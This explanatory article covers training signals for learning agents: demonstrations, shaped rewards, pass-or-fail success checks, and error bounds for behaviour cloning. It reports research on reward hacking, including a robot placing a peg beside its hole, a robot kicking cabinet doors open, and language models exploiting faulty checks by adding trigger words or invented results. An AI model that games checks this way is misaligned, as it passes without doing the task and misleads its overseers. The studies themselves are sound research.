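# When success-or-failure feedback can replace numeric rewards, and what demonstrations add

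## Three ways to tell a learning agent what to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns by trial and error to earn a high numeric reward. In supervised learning, by contrast, a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. A trainer can tell an agent what to do in three common ways. The trainer can record an expert doing the task and have the agent learn from the recordings. The trainer can also write a formula that scores the agent's behaviour as it goes along, or let the agent try and report at the end only whether it succeeded.

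The same choice comes up outside robotics. A developer who wants a language model to write software can show it good programs, give its programs numeric scores, or run them against tests and record a pass or a fail. Pass-or-fail feedback is usually the easiest to specify, but it gives the agent the least information. Whether it is enough to produce the behaviour the trainer wants depends on the task and especially on how good the agent already is when training starts.

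### A robot arm and a memory card

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a real robot arm to push a memory card into its slot on a computer's motherboard. The arm starts with the card in its gripper. It has to line the card up with the narrow openings on both sides of the slot and then press down. Slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it not fully inserted.

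The *state* at each moment consists of the camera images and the arm's readings of its own position. The agent uses the state to choose an *action*, a small movement of the gripper. The *policy* is the rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network. Policies normally assign probabilities to actions, so the same state can lead to different movements. An *attempt*, or trajectory, is one run at the task, from the first movement until the card is in or time runs out.

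A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after an action. The *return* is the total over the attempt:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (the discount factor) is a number at or just below 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards count slightly less. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest average return. The agent makes a batch of attempts with some randomness in its actions. The algorithm compares the returns and adjusts the network to make actions that led to better returns than expected more probable. Then the agent tries again with the new policy. Nothing in this loop depends on what a memory card is, so the trainer can convey the goal only through the reward and, if there are any, demonstrations.

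### Learning from demonstrations

A *demonstration* is a recorded attempt by an expert. For the card task, a person steers the arm with a hand controller while the computer stores each state and the action the person chose in it. Luo and colleagues recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations for each task.

*Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to train the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It uses no reward, and the arm needs no attempts of its own. (For language models, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning.) But the recordings contain only states that the expert reached. If the arm lets the card drift a few millimetres to the left, it may be in a state that no expert visited. Its next action is then partly a guess, and a bad guess takes it further from the recorded states, so errors compound over the attempt.

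The idea goes back to Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988), which described a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood. That first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road pictures, each paired with a computed steering direction, rather than from a human driver. In Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), the network learned in about five minutes while a person drove the van at about four miles per hour. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings held no examples of getting back to it. Pomerleau therefore shifted each camera image sideways in software to make 14 extra images in which the van appeared off-centre, and altered the steering direction in each to match.

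This remedy uses simple geometry to calculate how to steer back from a given sideways displacement. There is no such easy calculation for a card jammed against the rim of its slot, so somebody has to show the recovery. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a general procedure for collecting such examples, called DAgger (from "dataset aggregation"). The trainer first trains a policy to copy the expert's demonstrations, then runs it and has the expert label the states it reaches with the actions the expert would have taken there. The trainer adds these labels to the old data, retrains the policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. After some rounds, the data cover the situations the policy gets into, including those caused by its own mistakes. Robot trainers often use *corrections* for the same purpose.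 The expert watches the agent's own attempt and takes over to show the right action when it goes wrong.

Demonstrations can also provide indirect evidence of what the expert was trying to achieve. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), starts with behaviour assumed to be optimal and finds a reward that it maximises. An agent can then train on that reward and may learn what to do in states the expert never visited. But behaviour never singles out one reward. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any behaviour optimal. And an operator who always brings the card in from the left might do so out of preference or habit, or because a cable is in the way.

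Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can perform about as well as an expert, measured by the expert's own reward, without recovering that reward. Their motivating case was driving, where people can name the things that matter but would struggle to write down how to trade them off. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. For the card, the features might be sideways error, pressing force and time taken. Two policies that accumulate the same average amount of every feature earn the same return, whatever the weights are, so the agent only has to match the expert's averages. The guarantee depends on the list of features, though. If pressing force is missing from the list, an agent that bends the contacts can still match the expert on every listed feature.

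Even when a reward is derived from demonstrations, the trainer may still have to choose numbers. In *ConCent*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to replay a single demonstration of a block going into a hole, listed which surfaces touched and in what order, and rewarded a new policy for reproducing those contacts. Their reward is still a weighted sum of three terms.

### A designed numeric reward

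Instead of inferring a reward, the trainer can write one. A *shaped reward* is a numeric reward with added terms that guide the agent step by step towards success. Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *InsertAnything*, published one in full for pushing pegs into tight holes in simulation. It suits the memory card with little change, because a card also has to line up, turn to the right angle and go down. With the numbers they used for a hexagonal peg, the reward at every step would be:

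r = 2.5·A + 2.5·B + 2.5·G·C − 0.05·M − 0.1·J + E + H + S

| Term | What it does | Numbers to choose |
|---|---|---|
| A | grows as the card's sideways distance from its target shrinks | weight 2.5; steepness 50; height setting 2 |
| B | grows as the card's rotation error shrinks | weight 2.5; steepness 50; height setting 2 |
| C | grows as the card nears its final depth | weight 2.5; steepness 50; height setting 1 |
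| G | scales C down while the card is off to one side, and cancels it while the rotation error is 1° or more | decay rate 100 per metre; limit 1° |
| M | size of the movement, subtracted | weight 0.05 |
| J | change from the previous movement, subtracted | weight 0.1 |
| E, H, S | bonuses at every step for a card that is near the opening, partway down, and seated | three weights of 1; three depth limits; a sideways limit of 2.5 mm; a rotation limit of 0.1 radians |

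A, B and C share the formula 1/(e^(kd) + b + e^(−kd)), where d is the remaining error, k is the steepness and b is the height setting. The factor G is meant to discourage pressing before the card is in line. It reduces the depth term to 37 per cent of its value at a sideways error of 10 millimetres, and to 90 per cent at 1 millimetre.

That makes 21 numbers. A designer working on the card would probably want to add a force limit with its own weight, since excess force tilts the card. The formula also requires the exact positions of the card and slot at every step. A simulator provides these positions, but on a workbench somebody has to measure them.

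Ma and colleagues used the more complex reward because a simpler one had failed. The simpler reward used the plain distance between four points on the peg and their target positions, along with a rotation term and comparable bonuses and penalties. On a hexagonal hole with a clearance of 0.1 millimetres, the policy's success rate stayed near zero, compared with 98.2 per cent under the fuller formula. During training with the distance reward, they saw the policy set the peg down beside the hole, where its height was about right. They class this as *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward in a way the designer did not intend.

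Writing a reward by hand can take a lot of work. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) reprints a human-written reward for a simulated robot that opens cabinet doors. It has over 100 lines of code and more than 20 numbers to tune, and the people who wrote it reported spending over a month on it. Mu and colleagues had good reason to pick a laborious example, since they were presenting a way to learn such rewards automatically from success signals and two short yes-or-no functions, but readers can check the size of the reprinted code themselves.

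### A success signal

The counterpart for the card fits on one line:

r = 1 if the card is fully seated at the end of the attempt, otherwise 0

A *success signal* is a reward of this kind, one bit for a whole attempt. If the current policy succeeds with probability p (its *success rate*), the average return without discounting is 1·p + 0·(1 − p) = p, so maximising return is the same as maximising the chance of success. But the agent gets no indication when a failed attempt came close. A *graded reward* would provide this by giving partial credit for a finished attempt, such as half a point for a card that is halfway down.

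The *success check*, which is whatever produces the 1 or the 0, still takes some work. It may be a person, as in the memory-card task of *Event2Reward* (2026), where a human operator judges whether the card is in a slot with a tolerance of about 2 millimetres. It may also be a trained classifier. *PAKT* (2026), which also includes memory-card insertion, feeds camera images to a neural network and gives a reward of 1 when the network's score exceeds 0.85. For a similar classifier, Luo and colleagues collected about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure per task, which took them around five minutes. Their classifiers were generally right more than 95 per cent of the time, but a classifier can still give a *false pass*, which means it accepts an attempt in which the agent did not do the task as intended.

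Someone also has to decide what counts as success. Luo and colleagues count the card as inserted when it is fully in but the lock has not engaged, because an unlocked card is easy to pull out for the next attempt. *Event2Reward* does not require the retaining clips to engage either. This makes sense for training, but a person assembling a computer would presumably want the card locked, and Luo and colleagues suggest an extra push to lock it after the policy has finished.

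### Specifying the behaviour and learning it

A training signal can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can specify the wrong behaviour, so that the policy that scores best under it is not the one the trainer wanted. It can also specify the right behaviour but be useless because the agent cannot learn from it in a feasible number of attempts.

The peg ended up beside the hole mostly because the policy had difficulty finding the way in, though the failure looks like the result of a badly specified reward. A fully inserted peg would still have scored highest under the distance reward, since every distance would then be zero. Ma and colleagues also tried training with the target raised by 20 millimetres and then restoring the true target, keeping the distance reward throughout, and the policy reached a success rate of 96.5 per cent.

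The cabinet doors show the reverse. Mu and colleagues left single-door cabinets out of their experiments because a robot can open them by kicking the side of the door, and agents readily learn to do so from a success signal alone. The check tested only whether the door ended up open far enough and at rest, so if the designer wanted the robot to use the handle, each successful kick was a false pass.

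People will rarely disagree about whether the memory card is seated, so the success signal specifies the task fairly well. Learning from it is harder. Suppose that an untrained arm, moving more or less at random, would seat the card once in 10,000 attempts of ten seconds each. On average, it would need about 28 hours of continuous trying to get its first reward of 1. Until then, every return is 0 and the algorithm has no basis for preferring one action to another. An arm that already succeeds once in ten attempts gets a success about every 100 seconds. The two arms differ in *coverage*, which is how much probability the starting policy, or the data, already gives to good behaviour.

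Demonstrations can raise coverage, so trainers often combine the methods. Luo and colleagues used demonstrations, corrections and a success signal together on the real card. A shaped reward instead gets round the long wait by giving feedback before the first success. Each added term is a new chance to specify the wrong thing, although one family of added terms provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Behaviour cloning involves no waiting, since the arm makes no attempts during training. But a demonstration contains only what the expert did, so either the trainer has to know which parts mattered or the agent has to guess.

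## What a success signal can and cannot specify

Reinforcement learning assumes that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives as it acts. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, called this assumption the *reward hypothesis*. Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, advises designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. In their chess example, a program should earn reward for winning but not for capturing pieces, since it might otherwise learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

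A success signal is completely consistent with this advice, because it indicates only whether an attempt met the goal, not how. But some goals are hard to express as a success-or-failure judgment of a single attempt. And when many policies meet the goal, the choice among them has to depend on something other than the signal.

### Goals that a reward can and cannot express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined the reward hypothesis by considering three things a designer might mean by a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of attempts. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. For each of the three meanings, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

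One of their examples has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it uses a different action in each state. Suppose that a robot arm goes back and forth between two workbenches and sticks a red or a blue label on whatever it finds there. The designer wants one bench to get red labels and the other blue, and doesn't mind which way round. Under a Markov reward, the return is the sum of a part earned at the first bench and a part earned at the second. Writing V(red, blue) for the return from using red at the first bench and blue at the second, this gives:

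V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue)

If both policies on the left earn the highest possible return, the returns of the two on the right must add up to the same total. Neither can exceed the maximum, so both must reach it. Any Markov reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

A success signal can easily specify this task, because the check looks at a whole attempt and returns 1 if the two benches got different colours. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, instead uses two numeric rewards and sets a minimum for each. One reward counts each blue label as +1 and the other counts it as −1, so the two minimums together require the discounted count of blue labels to be between 2 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the acceptable policies score about 5, while all blue scores 10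 and all red scores 0.

The success signal avoids the problem because it depends on what happened earlier in the attempt, and a numeric score for the whole attempt would work just as well. So would a Markov reward if the state included a record of what the arm had already done. A language model's state already includes all the text so far, so a reward on the last word can depend on everything before it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows more generally that if a designer's preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, the designer can assign a utility to every history and reward the agent at each step with the change in utility. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, about how preferences carry over when a step is added at the start.

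The four axioms still exclude some goals. One requires that the designer can compare any two outcomes, so no reward can encode a goal whose outcomes the designer considers incomparable, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Another, independence, requires that a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with A as a possible outcome over the same gamble with B in A's place. Suppose a trainer wants an arm to approach a slot from the left in half of its attempts and from the right in the other half, to spread the wear. If always approaching from the left earns an average of *a* and always approaching from the right earns *b*, the mixture earns (*a* + *b*)/2. That can't be higher than both *a* and *b*, so no signal given attempt by attempt, numeric or binary, makes the mixture the only best policy.

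Another limitation of success signals is that they sort attempts into only two classes. Abel and colleagues describe a small grid with a goal square and a fire square. If the signal is 1 for reaching the goal, an agent that walks into the fire gets the same 0 as one that never leaves the start. This matters when training produces an imperfect policy, as it usually does in complex environments.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the same argument to justify a strict standard, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones. The paper shows that, by this standard, Markov rewards cannot express most tasks of three kinds. Success signals that judge the whole attempt can express some of these tasks.

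A Markov reward can reproduce a trade-off between several rewards only if the trade-off is a fixed weighted sum. For example, except in degenerate cases, it can't rank policies by whichever objective they do worst on. A success check can set limits within an attempt, such as passing an attempt to insert a memory card only if the card is fully seated and the force never went above 20 newtons. But Skalse and Abate's objectives concern averages over attempts. A verdict on a single attempt can't express a goal such as "insert cards as fast as possible, provided that at least 99 per cent go in".

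**Aversion to risk.** A designer might prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, even though the second has the higher average (5.5). Such a preference is usually expressed by making each additional unit of return count for less. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards don't allow this when the discount factor is at least 0.5, because any two that rank all conceivable attempts the same way have returns that differ only by a scale factor and a constant. A success signal can express this preference. If an attempt passes when it earns at least 5, the safe policy scores 1 and the risky one averages 0.5. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) reprints a passage in which David Silver and colleagues list risk-averse utilities among the things a single numeric reward can represent. That is true of rewards on whole attempts but, by Skalse and Abate's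 theorem, not of Markov rewards in general.

**What the agent could have done.** The task "You should always be able to return to the start" is about what the agent can do, so the agent can satisfy it without ever returning. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*. A designer who knows the environment can work out which states allow a return and write a matching reward, but no single reward works in all environments. A success signal computed from a recording of the attempt has the same problem, since the recording contains only what happened. The check would need other information, such as advice from a person who knows the machine or the result of a final test in which the agent has to go back.

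### Turning numbers into pass-or-fail labels

A success signal can express some goals that a Markov reward can't. The reverse also seems true, since a yes-or-no rule can't rank one success above another. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective. One of them, linear temporal logic, uses a formula that is true or false of a whole attempt, and ranks policies by how likely they are to satisfy it. They proved that linear temporal logic and *reward machines* (numeric rewards with a small memory) can each express tasks that the other can't.

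The yes-or-no signal loses nothing, however, if the label can be random. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives the construction. Take any numeric return G with known lower and upper limits and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1:

Y = (G − G_min) / (G_max − G_min)

After each attempt, the computer draws a label R, which is 1 with probability Y, the attempt's rescaled return, and 0 otherwise. A policy's chance of getting a 1 therefore equals its expected rescaled return. Rescaling only shifts and stretches the returns, so the policy with the highest chance of a 1 also has the highest expected return.

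For example, suppose that returns lie between −10 and 10. Policy A earns 0 or 4 with equal probability, and policy B earns −2 or 2 with equal probability, so their average returns are 2 and 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, A's returns become 0.5 or 0.7, and B's become 0.4 or 0.6. If each rescaled return is the probability of a label of 1, A gets that label in 60 per cent of its attempts and B in 50 per cent, so the labels rank the policies in the same order as their average returns.

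But the labels are much noisier. The rescaled returns of each policy have a variance of only 0.01, while the labels have variances of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for B. To make the gap of 0.1 between the policies twice its standard error, a trainer would need 8 attempts from each policy with the numeric returns and 196 from each with the labels. In general:

variance of R = variance of Y + average of Y(1 − Y)

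The second term is the extra noise, which is largest when returns fall in the middle of the range and zero when they are already all-or-nothing.

The construction shows that a trainer can convey any bounded numeric objective with one bit of feedback per attempt, though the agent needs more attempts than it would with numeric feedback. Someone still has to design the numeric reward, because the construction takes it as input.

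Trainers more often turn a number into a label by setting a threshold, and this can change the objective. Suppose policy C gets a return of 10 in a tenth of its attempts and −10 in the rest, for an average of −8. If only returns above 9 count as success, C succeeds 10 per cent of the time and A and B never do, so the worst of the three policies ranks first. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options, one of which reliably returned about 0.9 while the others averaged 0.5 and varied widely. A moderately high threshold helped to identify the good option, but a very high one favoured the erratic options.

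### Many policies can have a perfect score

A success signal that specifies the goal correctly usually doesn't determine a single policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the example of a model with five possible outputs, the first three of which are correct. The starting policy produces the five outputs with probabilities of 10, 22, 18, 25 and 25 per cent, so it succeeds half the time. Any policy that produces only the first three succeeds 100 per cent of the time, whether it always gives the first output, divides its attempts equally among the three, or uses any other mixture. There are infinitely many such policies, and the signal ranks them all equally.

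Trainers of language models often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and this breaks the tie. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL). For a new policy q and a starting policy a, it is:

KL(q‖a) = sum over outputs y of q(y) · log( q(y) / a(y) )

It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as q puts more probability on outputs that were unlikely under a. The agent then maximises:

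success rate of q − β · KL(q‖a)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of every correct output by e^(1/β), leaves the incorrect ones unchanged, and rescales the probabilities to total 1. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability of incorrect outputs goes to zero and the correct ones keep their original proportions. In the example, the first three outputs end up with 20, 44 and 36 per cent. This limit is the starting policy *conditioned on success*. Running the starting policy repeatedly and discarding the failures would produce samples from it without any training.

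The reason is short. Write a* for the conditioned policy and p for the starting success rate. On correct outputs a(y) = p · a*(y), so for any policy q that always succeeds:

KL(q‖a) = KL(q‖a*) + log(1/p)

The second term is the same for every such policy, and the first is zero only when q is a*. In Dymetman's example, the conditioned policy has a divergence of log 2 (about 0.69), while the policy that always gives the first output has one of log 10 (about 2.30).

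With this penalty, a success signal therefore only filters out failed attempts, and the successful ones keep the relative frequencies they had under the starting policy. If an arm that learned from demonstrations approaches the slot from the left in 80 per cent of its successful attempts, the conditioned policy will do the same. Likewise, unless the check tests for them, a language model's tone, the layout of its programs, and whether it deletes its temporary files come from the starting policy, and often from the people who recorded the demonstrations.

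Conditioning on success can change how common the starting policy's habits are. Suppose that half of an arm's attempts are careful and succeed 10 per cent of the time, and the other half scrape the circuit board and succeed 50 per cent of the time. Careful successes then make up 5 per cent of all attempts and rough ones 25 per cent. After conditioning on success, the arm scrapes the board in five attempts out of six, though the trainer never rewarded scraping. A trainer who wants to protect the board has to include scraping in the success check or start from a policy that seldom scrapes.

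Training may also fail to reach the conditioned policy. Dymetman gives a toy case with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, in which a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The trainable policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it can't represent the conditioned policy. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), the best trainable policy under this objective produces 0, 0, 0 in 97 per cent of its attempts. It gets an almost perfect score by nearly abandoning the other eight correct sequences. Experimenters have measured similar losses of variety in full-sized language models.

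Some trainers leave out the penalty altogether. The path that training takes from the starting policy then determines which correct solutions the trained policy favours. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version of GRPO, a common algorithm that makes a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In this model, the kind of correct solution that was most probable at the start eventually takes over, and the other kinds disappear instead of keeping their share.

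### Adding hints without changing the goal

Abel and colleagues distinguish between using reward to define a task and using it to leave "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task. A shaped reward adds bread crumbs, but the agent may pursue them instead of the task.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), found a form of shaping that avoids this risk. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a *potential*, that gives every state a number. For the memory card, this could be minus the distance to the slot in centimetres. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it gets an additional reward of:

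F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Over an attempt with T steps, the additional rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every term in the middle cancels. If the potential is zero whenever an attempt ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the attempt started, so the agent's actions can't change it. The shaped return therefore ranks policies as the original return did, and the optimal policies stay the same.

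With γ = 1, an arm that moves the card from 10 centimetres away to 4 gets a reward of 6, long before its first success. If it then moves back to 10, it loses the 6. If the designer rewarded movement towards the slot without penalizing movement away, the arm could collect 6 over and over by going back and forth. The distance terms in the peg-insertion formula of Ma and colleagues aren't potential-based either, since the arm collects them at every step while it stays close.

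The condition about endings is easy to overlook. If time runs out with the card 1 centimetre from the slot, the potential has to go to zero at that moment, even though the card is still outside. If the designer leaves it at −1, an arm that stops there receives more total reward than one that stops 10 centimetres away. The success signal has then become a graded reward that gives credit for near misses, which may be sensible but is a different objective.

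Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an added term that depends only on the states and the action isn't potential-based, it changes the optimal policy for some environment and some original reward. Potential-based shaping is therefore the only form guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the designer doesn't know the environment in detail. The theorem concerns only which policies are best, so a badly chosen potential can still send the agent in the wrong direction for much of its training.

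### When the check makes mistakes

So far the success check has been right every time. Real checks make errors of two kinds. The *true-pass rate* (TPR) is the share of good attempts that the check accepts, and the *false-pass rate* (FPR) is the share of bad attempts that it accepts. If the policy really succeeds with probability p, the pass rate that the trainer observes is:

observed pass rate = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·p

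Even a good check can produce mostly false passes when success is rare. Take a check that accepts 95 per cent of good attempts and 5 per cent of bad ones:

| Real success rate | Observed pass rate | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% |
| 10% | 14% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 86% | 0.6% |

In the first row, 10 of the 1,000 attempts are good, and about 9.5 of those pass. About 49.5 of the 990 bad attempts also pass, so a trainer who used the passing attempts as demonstrations would be teaching the agent mostly from bad ones.

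These errors harm reinforcement learning less than one might expect from the figures above, because it compares attempts with each other. As long as the two error rates are fixed, the observed pass rate rises linearly with p, with a slope of TPR − FPR, here 0.90. A policy that succeeds more often therefore also has a higher observed pass rate. The errors shrink the differences between policies by a tenth and add noise, but they preserve the ranking.

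In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO training, the share of bad attempts falls if TPR is greater than FPR, stays the same if the two are equal, and rises to 100 per cent if TPR is lower. How far TPR exceeds FPR affects only how fast the policy improves, and with unlimited training the policy ends up as good as it would with a perfect check. They tested this by adding random errors to the checks while a small language model learned to write Python programs, and the model's accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

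Real training runs are finite. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports a result, from the same experiments, that the simple theory doesn't predict. With TPR − FPR held at 0.3, the model finished at 16.0 per cent when most errors were false rejections and at 14.6 per cent when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 per cent with no errors. Both kinds of error left the model worse off, and false passes did somewhat more damage.

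All of this assumes that the error rates stay the same whatever the agent does. They do if the errors are random, but most checks make mistakes for particular reasons, and an agent can learn to cause those mistakes. Suppose that at the start of training 10 per cent of attempts are good, 89 per cent are ordinary failures, and 1 per cent are failures that use a trick. The check passes 95 per cent of the good attempts, none of the ordinary failures and every trick. The false-pass rate measured at this stage is about 1 per cent. But a policy that always does the task properly would pass 95 per cent of the time, while one that always uses the trick would pass every time. The highest-scoring policy is therefore the one that always uses the trick, and its false-pass rate is 100 per cent.

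In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They started with a perfect check of the answers and deliberately added known kinds of error. Random errors, at rates of 20 and 50 per cent, delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the check accepted answers that were only close, the false-pass rate rose to nearly 100 per cent within about 50 training steps. Almost every attempt then passed, so the models had little left to learn from, and accuracy stalled below its normal level.

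A check that accepted any output containing the word "python" did far more harm. The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, against 85.6 per cent with a perfect check. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. According to Egashira and colleagues, the effect depends on how often the starting policy already produces the trigger and how much it gains by doing so. Gupta and Joshi report that when a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

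False rejections did less damage, because the model could learn to avoid them and still do the task. When the check rejected correct answers in English, the model began to answer in Chinese, although the trainers had never meant the signal to specify a language.

A flawed check doesn't always lead to exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. The share of false passes didn't grow, which is what Rad and colleagues' theory predicts for a check whose true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate. Still, close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs. Gupta and Joshi found no comparable theory for errors that an agent can learn to trigger. Because error rates measured before training describe only the starting policy's attempts, they recommend measuring them again on the trained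 policy's attempts.

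## How far copying an expert can go, in theory

Behaviour cloning trains without a success check, so a faulty check can't affect it. But the policy's errors can compound once they lead it into states that the expert's demonstrations don't cover. How much this lowers performance depends partly on the length of the attempt.

### How mistakes add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from copying errors can grow with the square of the length of an attempt. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short derivation. Suppose that an attempt has H steps, and that the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step while it is still in states the expert visited. In the worst case it never finds its way back after the first mistake, and every step from then on costs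 one unit. It makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and then loses H − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is:

H·ε + (H − 1)·ε(1 − ε) + … + 1·ε(1 − ε)^(H−1)

Since 1 − ε is less than 1, this is at most ε·(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2, which is of order εH². A policy that errs once in 1,000 steps does as follows:

| Steps in the attempt | Chance of at least one mistake | Expected loss if each mistake costs one step | Expected loss if the policy never recovers |
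|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 368 |

The H² bound applies to tasks in which every step counts, such as staying on a road. If only the final result counts, as with the memory card, mistakes can at worst make the attempt fail, so the success rate falls by no more than the chance of making any mistake, which is at most εH.

The loss from a mistake also depends on whether anyone could correct it. Ross and colleagues define u as the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a policy errs with probability ε in the states it reaches, its loss is at most u·H·ε. A driver who drifts towards the kerb can steer back in a few steps, so u is small. If an arm drops the card on the floor, even the expert may be unable to recover for the rest of the attempt, and u is close to H. DAgger can benefit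 from a small u because it collects the expert's answers in the states the policy reaches.

These results don't rule out a better way of learning from demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic loss assumed a policy with a given error rate, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would copy the expert in that example perfectly after one demonstration. They show that any algorithm given N demonstrations in an environment with S states and attempts of length H has a worst-case loss at least of order S·H²/N, so attempts twice as long require four times as many demonstrations for the same loss.

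This bound holds even if the learner can make N attempts of its own and ask the expert what to do in every state along the way. In a state that never came up in training, the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads. Plain behaviour cloning achieves the bound when the expert always acts the same way in the same state. Knowing how the environment responds to actions reduces the loss to order S·H^1.5/N or better.

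### When the length stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a bound in which H doesn't appear at all. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, with probability at least 1 − δ:

loss ≤ 8R · log(2M/δ) / N

Here R is the largest total reward that an attempt can earn, M is the number of candidate policies and N is the number of demonstrations. With a success signal, R is 1. If there are a million candidates and δ is 0.05, then 1,400 demonstrations keep the copy's success rate within ten percentage points of the expert's, whether an attempt has 100 steps or 10,000. (A neural network isn't a list of a million policies, so the figures only illustrate the formula.)

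This result is compatible with the worst-case result because the assumptions differ. Rajaraman and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, so the total reward can be as large as H. They also let the expert follow a different rule at each step, which gives the learner H times as much to learn. Each assumption adds one factor of H to their bound. Foster and colleagues cap the total reward and assume that one policy, such as a single neural network, serves for all steps. If either assumption fails, their bound also gains a factor of H.

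The newer analysis also changes what training minimises, from the number of wrong predictions to *log loss*. The penalty at each step is log(1/q), where q is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. The sum of these penalties over a demonstration measures how improbable the whole recording is under the policy, so training fits the policy to entire attempts.

That lets us directly bound the chance that the copy departs from the expert at least once in an attempt, instead of bounding the error per step and multiplying by H. The copy and the expert are in the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever one is in control. If that chance is low on the expert's recordings, it is equally low on the copy's own attempts.

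The bound also requires one of the candidate policies to match the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving the copy the same network architecture as the expert. Longer attempts didn't increase the loss on a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but they did on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex expert.

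Human experts fit these assumptions less well. If the expert's actions vary at random, the loss may shrink only in proportion to 1/√N, and when every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H² again. If no candidate policy matches the expert, some error per step remains regardless of N, and in general the resulting loss still grows with H. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), which studies tasks where the agent sees only part of the state, found that behaviour cloning got much worse as attempts got longer, while DAgger worsened less. It suggests that this kind of mismatch, more than a shortage of data, may be the main reason errors grow with length.

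Foster and colleagues also proved that corrections can't improve on their bound in general, though they can help a lot in particular cases. In one example, the expert's first move is very complicated, but a simple second move makes up for getting it wrong. DAgger can learn the second move without getting the first one right, whereas an algorithm that only sees recordings has to learn the complicated move.

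### Actions that are never exactly right

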